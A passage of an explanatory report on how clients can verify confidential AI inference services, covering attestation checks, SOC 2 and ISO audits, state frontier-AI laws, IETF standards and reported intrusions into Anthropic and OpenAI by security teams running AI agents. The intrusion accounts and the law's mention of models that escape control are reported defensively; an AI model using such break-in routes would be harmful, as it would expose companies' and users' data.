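The client must also check the server's attestation properly. In a conventional audit, Cure53 found that ExpressAI's web client marked the server's measurement as trusted without comparing it with anything, and did not verify AMD's signature. Someone with access to the backend could have substituted a malicious server, and users would still have seen a successful verification. ExpressVPN called the fault a leftover from development and fixed it during the test.

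0G's *Verifiable Execution* makes the verification of responses optional and advises that most chat applications don't need it. The result arrives with the model's answer, so by the time a customer learns that the check failed, they have already sent the prompt. Chutes' *Private inference* warns developers not to call evidence a verified attestation if their software has only read it and has not checked the signatures.

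Live attestation provides even less assurance when strangers hold the machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that networks open to any operator need more protection than current attestation provides. Chutes and 0G both use Intel TDX, so they are at risk of the key theft that the TEE.fail team demonstrated. A miner on Chutes' network may keep a server at home, unsupervised. For such a network, open code and a valid attestation are strong evidence only if someone trustworthy also controls access to the hardware.

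## SOC 2 reports, ISO certificates and audits required by law

Business customers who ask a large AI provider about security usually get a compliance report rather than a technical review like the one NCC Group did of Google's Private AI Compute. The most common type in the United States is the SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines a company's controls under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest SOC 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026.

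### How the audit works

The company's management first describes the service and its controls, meaning the procedures and technical settings it uses to meet the AICPA's criteria. The criteria are broad. For example, they require a company to restrict access to its systems but let it decide how. Management also signs a statement that the description is accurate and the controls worked, and the accounting firm then tests whether this is true.

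The SOC 2 criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and processing integrity (whether processing is complete and accurate). Only security is compulsory. OpenAI's report covers every category except processing integrity. On a page for business customers, OpenAI writes that an auditor evaluated it to confirm that its controls "align with industry standards for security and confidentiality". In a SOC 2 audit, the company chooses most of the controls itself, so the audit is not the comparison with a fixed technical benchmark that this wording suggests.

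If a control operates hundreds of times a year, the auditors usually test a sample. To check that access requests were approved, they might pick 25 from a list of all the requests and ask to see who approved each one. They record each failure of the control as an exception. The report lists every control with its test and result, and gives the auditors' overall opinion. That opinion can be favourable despite some exceptions, so a client who reads only the opinion may miss them.

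A SOC 2 report also lists the controls that the provider relies on others to carry out. Some are the client's responsibility, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. Others belong to suppliers, such as the company that runs the data centre. The auditors can test a supplier's controls too, but more often the report only names the supplier and lists what the provider expects of it. The client then needs the supplier's own report to learn who can enter the server rooms, which matters because attacks like TEE.fail require physical access to a server.

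A Type 1 report describes a company's controls on a single date and includes the auditors' judgment of whether their design is suitable. The auditors don't test whether staff followed the controls over time. A Type 2 report adds those tests for a period, usually three to 12 months. The *Trust Center* page of Mycroft, a small company, lists a Type 1 report dated 24 June 2025 and a Type 2 report for 15 June to 15 September that year. OpenAI's Type 2 report covers a period four times as long, so lapses had more time to appear.

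Few companies publish even the main result. The chatbot vendor CustomGPT.ai does, reporting in *SOC 2 compliance* that the accounting firm INTERCERT tested 165 controls over a year and found no exceptions. That result could reflect well-run controls, undemanding controls or shallow testing. The vendor chooses and pays the auditor, and a reader who saw only the total could hardly tell a sound clean report from an unsupported one. CustomGPT.ai also calls the result a "certification", although a SOC 2 audit ends in an accountant's opinion, not a certificate.

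OpenAI does not make its report public, but gives it to customers who have an account on its portal. Salesforce, the business software company, also makes OpenAI's documents available. Under the terms on Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page, anyone who opens them accepts a binding confidentiality agreement for themselves and their employer. A customer who notices a weak test is therefore probably not free to disclose it publicly, whereas anyone can criticise the published reviews of the WhatsApp service. A SOC 3 report, the public format that Apple chose for Private Cloud Compute, includes the auditor's opinion but omits the individual tests and their results.

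### The age of the evidence

OpenAI has lengthened the period covered by each audit of its controls from six months to 12, which it says gives customers a more comprehensive assessment. It warned customers on its portal that they might notice a temporary gap, but the periods are continuous, since the previous one ended on 30 June 2025 and the new one began the next day. Customers did have to wait longer for the evidence, because OpenAI planned to release the new report in the third quarter of 2026. If a control failed in July 2025, they would have learned of it about a year later.

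Other companies report more often. The reference site stateofai.pages.dev gives the schedule for Microsoft's Azure cloud, but it is a weak source because it is unsigned. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page for its AI products, Einstein and Agentforce, lists four successive reporting periods, each overlapping the next by a month. Each report is dated about six weeks after its period ended.

| Service | Period of each report | Time between reports |
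|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months | 12 months |
| Microsoft Azure | 12 months | 6 months |
| Salesforce's AI products | 5 months | 4 months |

A Type 2 report is evidence only about the period it covers. Companies often issue a letter for the months since then, in which management states that nothing important has changed, but the auditors do not check it. OpenAI began testing its confidential inference service with customers in November 2026, more than four months after the latest period ended, so the current report cannot show how that service operates with customers' data.

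### What a clean result on administrator access means

Suppose a provider requires a manager to approve each engineer's request for administrator access to its AI servers. The provider grants 400 requests in a year. The auditors pick 25 at random, find an approval for each, and report no exceptions.

The sample leaves some doubt about the other 375. If four of the 400 requests had no approval, the probability that the auditors would miss all four is

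C(396, 25) / C(400, 25) ≈ 0.77

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With a sample of 60, the probability is still 52 per cent. Auditors accept this because they want to know whether a control generally works, and four lapses in 400 might not change their opinion.

However, a larger sample would not answer the question about prompts, because the control allows some engineers to have administrator access. An engineer with a valid approval could copy prompts from an ordinary server's memory, and the control would still have worked as the provider described it.

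Other controls can reduce this risk, such as recording everything administrators do or requiring a second engineer to be present. Auditors can test both, and both make misuse easier to detect, but the engineers can still read the memory. Confidential inference is supposed to prevent this. Testing whether it does requires attacking the system as an administrator would, as Trail of Bits did when it started WhatsApp's CVMs under hypervisors it had modified.

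A SOC 2 report could cover a control that allows servers to run only software listed in a transparency log. Management would describe the control, and the auditors would test it on a sample of restarts. Apple's reports on how it provisions its servers come fairly close to this. But the AICPA's criteria do not require such a control, so auditors would not count its absence as an exception.

### What ISO certificates and FedRAMP add

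ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside certification body examines how a company identifies risks, chooses controls, assigns responsibility and corrects faults. If the company meets the standard, it receives a certificate valid for three years, subject to smaller yearly audits. The statement of applicability is more informative than the certificate because it lists the controls the company has chosen and its reasons for leaving others out. OpenAI publishes its ISO 27001 certificate and also reports certification under related standards for cloud security (ISO 27017), personal data in public clouds (ISO 27018) and privacy management (ISO 27701).

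ISO 42001, published in 2023, takes a similar approach to AI. The auditors ask, for example, whether a company assesses how its AI systems affect people, how it manages the data behind them, and who is responsible for those systems. An annex contains 38 controls on the governance of AI systems, which a company could satisfy even if its administrators could read every prompt.

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. Its Low, Moderate and High levels reflect how much harm a security failure could cause. In the traditional process, an independent assessor tests the service against a long catalogue of federal security controls and runs a penetration test, and the provider must then submit regular vulnerability scans. This is a closer technical examination than an ISO 27001 audit. OpenAI was approved in April 2026 through FedRAMP 20x, according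 to stateofai.pages.dev. This newer route relies more on automated evidence.

Each of these assessments covers only the products within its scope. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists eight business products with a SOC 2 report or ISO certificates, including the programming interface (API) and ChatGPT Enterprise. Six of the eight have all three assessments in the table, while ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for running voice and chat agents, each have two. The page lists no consumer plan, so a person with a private ChatGPT account cannot assume that any of these audits covered it. FedRAMP approval applies only to separate government versions of ChatGPT and the API, so it does not cover companies' use of the ordinary API.

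Second-hand lists of certificates are unreliable. The reference site credits OpenAI with ISO 42001, which does not appear in OpenAI's own table.

None of these standards requires a provider to hide data from its own administrators during processing. They do address two dangers that many clients are more likely to face, by requiring protection against outsiders and making it less likely that a careless employee has access without a reason.

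### What Anthropic, Google and Microsoft offer

Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft have announced ISO 42001 certificates for some of their AI services, and all three give customers SOC 2 reports. Google Cloud also publishes a SOC 3 report that anyone can read. Microsoft issues its reports twice a year, so Azure customers get more recent evidence than OpenAI's customers do.

According to stateofai.pages.dev as of April 2026, Anthropic's SOC 2 Type 2 report covers the Claude APIs and web applications, audit logging, and zero data retention. The last item could be useful to a client because zero retention is otherwise only a contractual promise, and here an accounting firm may have tested some of the controls behind it, such as the deletion of stored prompts. Testing deletion would not show whether an employee could read a prompt before the system deleted it.

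The four companies differ mainly in the scope and timing of their audits. On the available evidence, none of their general compliance reports shows that administrators cannot read prompts, so a client would learn little about this by comparing how many certificates each company holds.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, news emerged that Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup Anthropic had not hired, had broken into some of Anthropic's business systems. The startup, founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, had run AI agents against Anthropic under the company's bug bounty programme. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents found paths to sensitive information in less than 12 hours, citing a draft of Cathedral's findings that the Washington Post had reviewed.

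The agents got in through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages, some of which discussed advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems and had reached data that included business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not reached the source code, the model weights or users' conversations with Claude.

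凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Post's article, gives further details. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

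Cathedral wrote that its findings showed a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible.

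Cathedral and Anthropic each have a commercial interest in their version. Cathedral sells cybersecurity tools to governments and companies, and Anthropic sells a service to customers who want their data kept safe. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, who read the draft at the Post's request. He said the researchers had found a significant problem. He called outside software connected to company systems a difficult problem for everyone, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Neither company has published a complete account that would settle the dispute about the bounty rules.

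For a client concerned about prompts, the result is moderately reassuring. Cathedral lists no customer conversations among what it reached, which matches Anthropic's account. But several days of failed attempts by one team are weak evidence that Anthropic's own software is secure. The test also does not show how far a thief could have gone from the business systems, because Cathedral says it limited its access and Anthropic soon ended that access.

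The intrusion could also have happened despite a clean SOC 2 report. If the stated scope of Anthropic's report is correct, the audit focused on the products that customers use, while Cathedral entered through sales and administrative tools. Auditors may check that a company assesses its suppliers, but they do not normally search the suppliers' software for new flaws.

Something similar happened to OpenAI a few weeks earlier, when three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into the company, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Yildirim adds that the flaws exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, so this case came closer to users' conversations than Cathedral's did. News of the break-in came in September 2026, after the period covered by OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report.

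### The audit that Illinois will require

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose which outside audits to buy. From 2028, an Illinois law will require every large frontier developer to undergo an outside audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), in July 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the law as a change from self-reported compliance to outside verification.

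The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This definition excludes companies that only run other developers' models, so it probably excludes most small vendors of confidential inference, such as Tinfoil, which run open models.

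Each large developer will have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

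The annual audit checks whether the developer has complied with these duties. As in a SOC 2 audit, the developer writes much of the text that the auditors judge it against. The law requires the framework to cover ten subjects, but the developer has considerable freedom over what to promise on each.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result. These rules exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer. They are less clear about a firm that also earns large consulting fees from it, because the law does not define "financial interest". The developer still selects the auditor, and the audit provisions do not require it to change firms periodically.

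Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what they publish. Developers may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the premises or restricting notes and copies. The law does not expressly require access to live servers, so an auditor who wanted to test them would have to argue that they count as "materials".

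The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviation. It must also assess internal controls in detail, name the people who carried out the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. OpenAI's SOC 2 report is available only to customers who accept its terms.

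Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. A developer may be able to comply by following a federal rule instead, if Illinois designates one that requires equivalent outside audits.

### California, New York and the security of prompts

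DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, calls California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law very similar in scope and substance, with the Illinois audit as the prominent exception. All three require developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and to report serious incidents to the state. Illinois and New York require incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

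| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Must an outsider audit the developer? | Every year from 2028 | No |
| Who counts as independent? | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer, or the developer in it | No rule, because no audit is required |
| What must the developer publish? | Framework, transparency reports, audit summary and redacted audit report | Framework and transparency reports |
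| Must it protect prompts from its own staff? | No specific duty | No specific duty |

The Illinois law comes closest to addressing the security of AI servers in a clause on model weights. The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer, including by insiders. California's law has the same clause. Neither law defines "unreleased". If the term means weights that the company has not published, the clause covers the weights of commercial models on the servers that answer customers' requests. If it means models that are not yet on the market, the clause mostly excludes those servers. Even under the wider reading, a developer could comply by protecting the weights while leaving prompts readable.

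Illinois's incident rules also leave out privacy breaches. Unauthorised access to model weights is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A leak of millions of prompts would not qualify by itself, nor would an intrusion like Cathedral's.

A developer could extend the audit by adding server security to its framework, because the law requires it to follow that framework. It has little incentive to, since each added promise gives the auditor something else to check. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. A false claim that employees cannot read users' prompts would normally fall outside that ban, so customers would have to rely on their contracts and on general laws against deceptive business practices.

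## What a client can ask for and how to check it

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise its patient notes. A vendor offers a confidential inference service that runs CVMs on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. It supplies a SOC 2 report, a two-page summary of last year's security review, and a promise that its staff cannot read prompts. The hospital can ask for better documents, but these describe only what reviewers found in the past. It can also have its own software check the servers at every connection, which shows what is running now but not whether anyone competent has examined it. Most of the work is in confirming that the software now running is the software that was reviewed.

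### The evidence to request

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full review report, with exclusions | What the reviewers tested and what they skipped | The security of the parts they skipped |
| Findings table with fix status | Which flaws the vendor repaired and who confirmed it | Flaws nobody found |
| Exact code version reviewed | Which program the findings apply to | What has changed since |
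| Live attestation | Which software is running, on what kind of chip | Whether the software is secure |
| Access to the transparency log | Every version the vendor has approved | What each version does |
| Reproducible build | That the running program matches the source code | Flaws in the source code |
| GPU attestation | That a genuine GPU is in its protected mode | Where the prompt goes if the CVM is compromised |
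| Approved chip identities | That the processor belongs to the vendor's fleet | Who can physically reach it |
| Current compliance report | Whether staff followed general controls in a stated period | What an administrator can read in memory |
| Incident notice | Problems the vendor has noticed | Problems it has missed |
| Contractual right to audit | Answers to questions the hospital chooses | Anything outside the agreed access |

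A review report is useful only if the hospital can tell which program it describes. Hess and colleagues list the targets of their WhatsApp review by platform and programming language, but give no commit identifier (the label of one exact version of the source code) or image hash. A researcher with a copy of today's server image therefore cannot tell from that list how much of the image the reviewers saw. The hospital should ask for both identifiers in any report it relies on, since reviewers can add them with almost no effort.

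Hess and colleagues recommend checking a chip against the approved list using the identity in AMD's certificate for the chip's key. They warn that the identity field in the attestation report is not sufficient. They also advise against VLEK, AMD's alternative key for registered cloud providers, because a single compromised chip could leak it.

The audit clause should name the source code, the live servers and the data centre, and let the hospital choose the firm. A clause that says only "the hospital may audit the vendor" invites a dispute later. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests that a company could let an auditor request attestations from all its deployments. This right would be useful to the hospital's auditor because an ordinary client sees only the machine that answers its request.

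The incident clause should cover more than confirmed theft of data. The hospital needs to hear within days about a withdrawn software version, a log entry the vendor cannot explain, or a new attack on the vendor's type of chip. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta prepare a response plan for each component. Meta now says that if a flaw weakens its guarantees and no fix is imminent, it will "evaluate disabling" the service. A hospital should ask for a firmer commitment, because the vendor has a financial reason to keep the service running.

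Patient notes stay sensitive for decades, so the hospital should also ask whether the connection uses post-quantum key exchange. Without it, someone could record the encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. Attestation does not prevent this, and WhatsApp's service had no protection against it when Hess and colleagues reviewed the service.

### The IETF's attestation standards

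The hospital's IT department probably cannot interpret an attestation report unaided. *RFC 9334*, published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, divides the work of checking a report into roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares this evidence with reference values, such as the measurements of acceptable software, and issues a result. The relying party, here the hospital, uses the result to decide whether to send data.

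In the "passport model", the server sends its evidence to a verifier and passes the result to the hospital. The OpenPcc prototype uses this model with Intel's verification service. In the "background-check model", the server sends its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it to a verifier. One program can also act as both verifier and relying party, as WhatsApp's app does.

The background-check model probably suits the hospital best, because the hospital can choose the verifier and keep a copy of the evidence. If the vendor supplies the only program that checks the evidence, somebody independent has to review that program too. ExpressVPN's web client, for example, reported successful checks that it had not made.

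The IETF has settled several of the formats. *RFC 9711*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines the Entity Attestation Token, a standard set of statements about a device's state. *RFC 9999 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (2026) adds a common wrapper for attestation messages. The IESG, the group that approves IETF standards, has approved a way to describe "measured components", such as firmware, programs loaded at startup or data in a file system. A list of these components would help the hospital spot any file that the server reads but does not measure, the kind of gap that caused serious flaws in WhatsApp's service.

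Reference values still lack a finished standard. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for them and says it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise evidence itself. The draft was in its last round of comments within the IETF working group in November 2026, according to the group's document list, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*. The list also includes proposals for combining Intel and GPU attestations and for signed receipts for AI inference, but these are individual drafts that the working group has not adopted.

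How to link an attestation to the encrypted connection is even less settled. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary TLS verifies a server's network name but gives no assurance about its software. The draft *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the two sides exchange attestation evidence through an existing TLS feature for authenticating an established connection. Trail of Bits recommends this draft to developers, but the responsible IETF group had not adopted it by September 2026. The group's only adopted document was a description of goals and use cases, according to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page.

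A hospital can write the finished formats into its contract, which would make it easier to change verifier or vendor. It still needs its own rules for which firmware is acceptable and which files the measurement must cover, because the formats do not determine either.

### Verification in six steps

The hospital's software starts by sending the server a fresh random value. In WhatsApp's service, the server puts this value in a bundle with its certificates and log proofs, and the chip signs a hash of the bundle together with a hash of the server's public key. If the response omits the value or contains a different one, the attestation may be a recording from an earlier session, and the hospital should send nothing. A correct value proves that the chip's key signed the report after the hospital created the value. The software measurement in the report may be older, because a server usually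 measures its software at startup, so the hospital must still trust that nothing has altered the software since.

*RFC 9334* also allows signed timestamps, but warns that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock. Meta now combines authenticated network time with a counter that the hypervisor cannot influence. A random value from the client is simpler and does not depend on the server's clock.

The second step is to check the chain of signatures. The chip's key signs the report, AMD's signing key signs the chip's key, and AMD's root key signs the signing key. The hospital's software must already hold the root key, since an attacker could supply a false one with the report. The software should also check that AMD has not revoked the signing key. A broken chain means the report did not come from a genuine AMD chip or somebody changed it on the way.

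Even if the chain is valid, the hospital must still trust AMD and trust that nobody has extracted the chip's key. After checking the chain, the hospital's software should therefore compare the chip's identity with the approved list. *RFC 9334* explains that a client may want to trust only particular devices because an attacker who physically possesses a device has more ways to attack it. The GPU has a separate chain that ends with NVIDIA. If the CVM checks that chain itself, the hospital should ask for a copy of the GPU's evidence with each attestation.

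Third, the software compares the patch level in the report with the level in the chip maker's certificate. If they differ, old or compromised firmware may be reporting a false version, and the hospital should treat the server as hostile. If they agree but the level is too low, the vendor may just be slow to install updates. The hospital should refuse the connection in both cases. Gloria Z argues that older firmware becomes insecure as soon as its flaws are known and a patch exists, so the hospital has to raise its minimum with each security update. The contract should say who bears the cost if this interrupts the service.

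The same report shows some of the chip's protective settings, including whether debugging is off. At the time of the review, WhatsApp's app did not enforce several optional settings, such as a ban on external memory devices, because Meta's software did not yet support them. Even if every setting is correct, the hospital is still exposed to unknown firmware flaws and physical attacks.

The software then looks up the measurement in the transparency log. It must use the correct log for the type of server, and reject entries that have expired or that the vendor has withdrawn. If the measurement is missing, the server is running software the vendor never publicly approved. The cause could be an attack or a mistake in a release, and the hospital should keep the evidence and demand an explanation. If the measurement is present, the hospital knows that the server is running a publicly recorded version,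 but the vendor may still have approved bad software.

The hospital can also keep its own dated copies of the log. WhatsApp's log numbers its entries in sequence, and outsiders can fetch the latest number and submission time from Cloudflare. Because that log has no Merkle tree, clients have to compare copies to find out whether they received different histories.

The fifth step requires people, and most hospitals would hire a security firm for it. If the build is reproducible, the firm compiles the source code and checks that the result's measurement matches the logged one. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as a different compiler version, but the vendor has to find the cause before the hospital can rely on the source. If the build is not reproducible, the firm has to inspect the finished image instead.

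Gloria Z describes a common alternative in which a trusted build service, such as GitHub Actions, compiles the program and signs a statement of where it came from. The hospital then has to trust the build service, but a single employee of the vendor can no longer swap in a different program unnoticed. Either way, somebody still has to check the source code for flaws.

Finally, the hospital compares the commit identifier and measurement with those in the review report. They will usually differ, which means that the reviewers' conclusions apply to another version. The hospital should then ask for a list of everything that has changed. A difference does not suggest an attack, and the hospital need not disconnect. If the versions match, the hospital must still trust the reviewers' competence and the parts they left out of the review.

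The first four steps belong in software that runs at every connection. A successful check on the day of purchase doesn't verify the server used for a later connection, because the host can start a second CVM with different software beside the first, as Gloria Z notes.

### Eighty releases after the audit

WhatsApp's service shows how quickly versions diverge. Trail of Bits finished its second fix review on 23 May 2025. Meta says it releases a new base image for its CVMs every week to pick up the latest kernel updates. From that date to 5 December 2026 is 561 days, and

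561 / 7 ≈ 80

so if Meta kept to this pace, it has released about 80 base images since the reviewers last looked at its fixes. This excludes separate updates to the applications and the models.

Most of these releases probably changed little. But suppose, purely for illustration, that one release in 100 introduces a serious flaw and that the releases are independent. The probability that at least one of the 80 did so is

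1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.55

or slightly more than even. With one in 200, it is still 33 per cent. The true rate is unknown, and later updates also remove flaws, so these figures do not measure the security of Meta's service. They do show why small changes deserve attention when there are many of them.

Stopping the updates would be worse, because old software accumulates known vulnerabilities. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an abstract for a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates among the challenges of this kind of infrastructure.

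### Keeping a review current

The remedy that takes the least work is to review the changes instead of the whole system. The reviewers keep the version they examined, compare each new release with it, and read what differs. One engineer-day for each weekly release would come to 52 days a year, slightly less than the 60 working days (12 engineer-weeks) Trail of Bits spent on its main WhatsApp review. A vendor could reduce the work by having routine kernel updates checked automatically and sending the reviewers only changes to its own code, the boot process and the log rules.

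Reviews of changes can miss problems that arise from many harmless-looking steps, so the hospital should also ask for a repeat audit at a fixed interval and after any major change, such as a new type of GPU. Hess and colleagues thought that repeat audits could be narrower than the first.

Publication deadlines matter because outside researchers cannot compare images until they are published. If log proofs for WhatsApp's CVM images still expire after three weeks, an image under a 90-day embargo goes out of use about ten weeks before researchers can inspect it, and Meta says embargoes can last longer. Researchers could still discover that the image had been malicious, but too late to warn anyone.

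The hospital should ask for a fixed maximum delay and an outside review of any change held back for longer, as Hess and colleagues proposed to Meta. That review should happen before the embargoed version handles the hospital's notes. Hess and colleagues also called for public tools that automatically collect, verify and archive everything in the log, which would spare each client from building its own.

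Vendors usually want to keep some items private, especially model weights and standing instructions. The hospital could ask the vendor to deposit these items with a third party, as NCC Group suggested to Meta. If the log holds a hash of each item, investigators can confirm that a deposited copy was the one in use on a given day. The third party must be independent of the vendor. It must also check each item's hash on arrival, or the parties may discover years later that it stored the wrong file.

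### Attestable Audits: tests that run inside a TEE

Another approach is to attach test results to the exact version that produced them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. It is designed for cases where a developer does not want to give an auditor its model, and the auditor does not want to reveal test questions that the developer could use to cheat.

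Both sides first check a TEE's attestation, then encrypt their material so that only this TEE can read it. The TEE runs the auditor's test code in a sandbox and produces one overall result. It then signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, test code and questions, and publishes the statement in a transparency log. When a user later sends a prompt, a TEE checks that the model it has loaded matches the log. It returns the answer with a signed statement that links the prompt, answer, model and audit result.

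The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The model had to be small, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed its weights to four bits each. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor with TEE | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Processor without TEE | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
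| GPU without TEE, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper's introduction gives the cost of TEE inference as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The first figure is correct (5.80 / 2.61 ≈ 2.2), but the second matches the cost of the unprotected CPU relative to the GPU (2.61 / 0.12 ≈ 21.7). At the paper's prices, TEE inference cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference (5.80 / 0.12).

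Most of that overhead comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times with protected GPUs. Protected H100s lost 15 to 17.5 per cent of their throughput in measurements with one model loaded, which suggests that the overhead could be much lower.

A security firm could write automated tests to check, for example, that a server program rejects a forbidden setting or blocks an unapproved log line. A TEE would run the tests on every release and sign the results together with the program's hash. The hospital would then know which version had passed, and the vendor would not have to show its code to the firm.

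But passing a test doesn't rule out flaws that the test doesn't cover. The consultants who reviewed WhatsApp's service found serious flaws by reading code, questioning engineers and trying attacks that Meta's tests had not covered. They also attacked CVMs with modified hypervisors. A test that runs entirely inside a TEE cannot reproduce those attacks because it doesn't give the auditor control of a real hypervisor. It is even less able to carry out physical attacks or inspect a data centre.

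Using a TEE to attest to the security of a service that depends on TEEs is also somewhat circular, because someone with a stolen attestation key could sign a perfect result for a test that never ran. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several vendors, so that each client can choose which vendor to trust. But one broken TEE could then leak the secret model or questions. A security test that runs published tests on published code has no such secrets to leak, so the idea may work better there than for benchmarks.

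### What outsiders can check for WhatsApp, Google and Apple

The three largest consumer services show how much a vendor can let outsiders inspect, although the hospital would not send patient notes through one.

| Step | WhatsApp | Google Private AI Compute | Apple Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a live attestation | App does so, with a fresh random value | Not in the 2025 design; Google has announced it for phones | Apple's devices do so |
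| Check the chip maker's certificate | App checks AMD's chain and the patch level | Not in the 2025 design | On the original servers, Apple is also the chip maker |
| Compare the measurement with a log | App does so; outsiders can query the log | Public log; Google has announced the check for phones | Devices do so; anyone can read the log |
| Inspect the server image | "Eligible researchers", sometimes after an embargo | Google promised wider access in 2025; extent unclear | Anyone with a suitable Mac, for the original servers |
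| Rebuild the image from source | No | No full rebuild | No full rebuild |
| Match it to a reviewed version | No version identifier in Trail of Bits' target list | Design has changed since NCC Group's 2025 review | No published commissioned review of the software |

No outsider can complete all six steps for any of the three systems. Apple is ahead on inspection. WhatsApp has the most detailed published review, but outsiders cannot match it to a current image.

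An individual gets whatever the vendor has published and the checks built into the app. WhatsApp also offers in-app transparency reports, which record the data and the log evidence for each use of Private Processing. A technically skilled user can compare these with the public log. An individual cannot negotiate a deadline for publishing images, demand notice of an incident or send an auditor into the data centre.

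A hospital can ask for all of these, along with the full review report under a confidentiality agreement and a list of approved chips. It can also write its own verification rules instead of accepting those in the vendor's app. Whether the vendor agrees will depend on the size of the contract. A small hospital could join others to pay for one audit and share the results, if the confidentiality agreement allows it. It should settle who may see the report before signing, because a report it cannot show to its own security advisers or regulator is of limited use.

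If the vendor refuses some requests, the hospital should prioritize live attestation that it can check with its own verification software, the full report with version identifiers, and a dated list of changes. Without those three, it cannot connect the vendor's claims to the machine that receives the notes, even if the vendor provides another compliance certificate.

### Does publication help attackers?

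Vendors sometimes refuse such requests, arguing that published details help attackers. The IETF's architecture, *RFC 9334*, gives this argument some support. It warns that someone who knows a device runs weak firmware can aim attacks better, and that reference values and verification rules may reveal the device's defences. It recommends paying attention to the confidentiality of such information.

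Publishing an image can also reveal a flaw that the vendor has just fixed, because anyone can compare the image with the previous one. The vendor's servers may already have the fix, but other companies that use the same kernel or firmware may not. This is a good reason for a short embargo and the main reason Meta gives for its delays.

The argument is much weaker as a reason for permanent secrecy. Confidential inference is supposed to protect users from the operator's own staff, who may already have the source code, the configuration files and the list of unpatched machines. Secrecy mainly keeps this material from outsiders who might report a flaw. Drinor Selmanaj found the start-up flaw in Apple's servers using published software and source code, and Apple repaired it. A malicious reader could have found the same flaw, but without publication only Apple's staff, its contractors and intruders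 could have looked for it.

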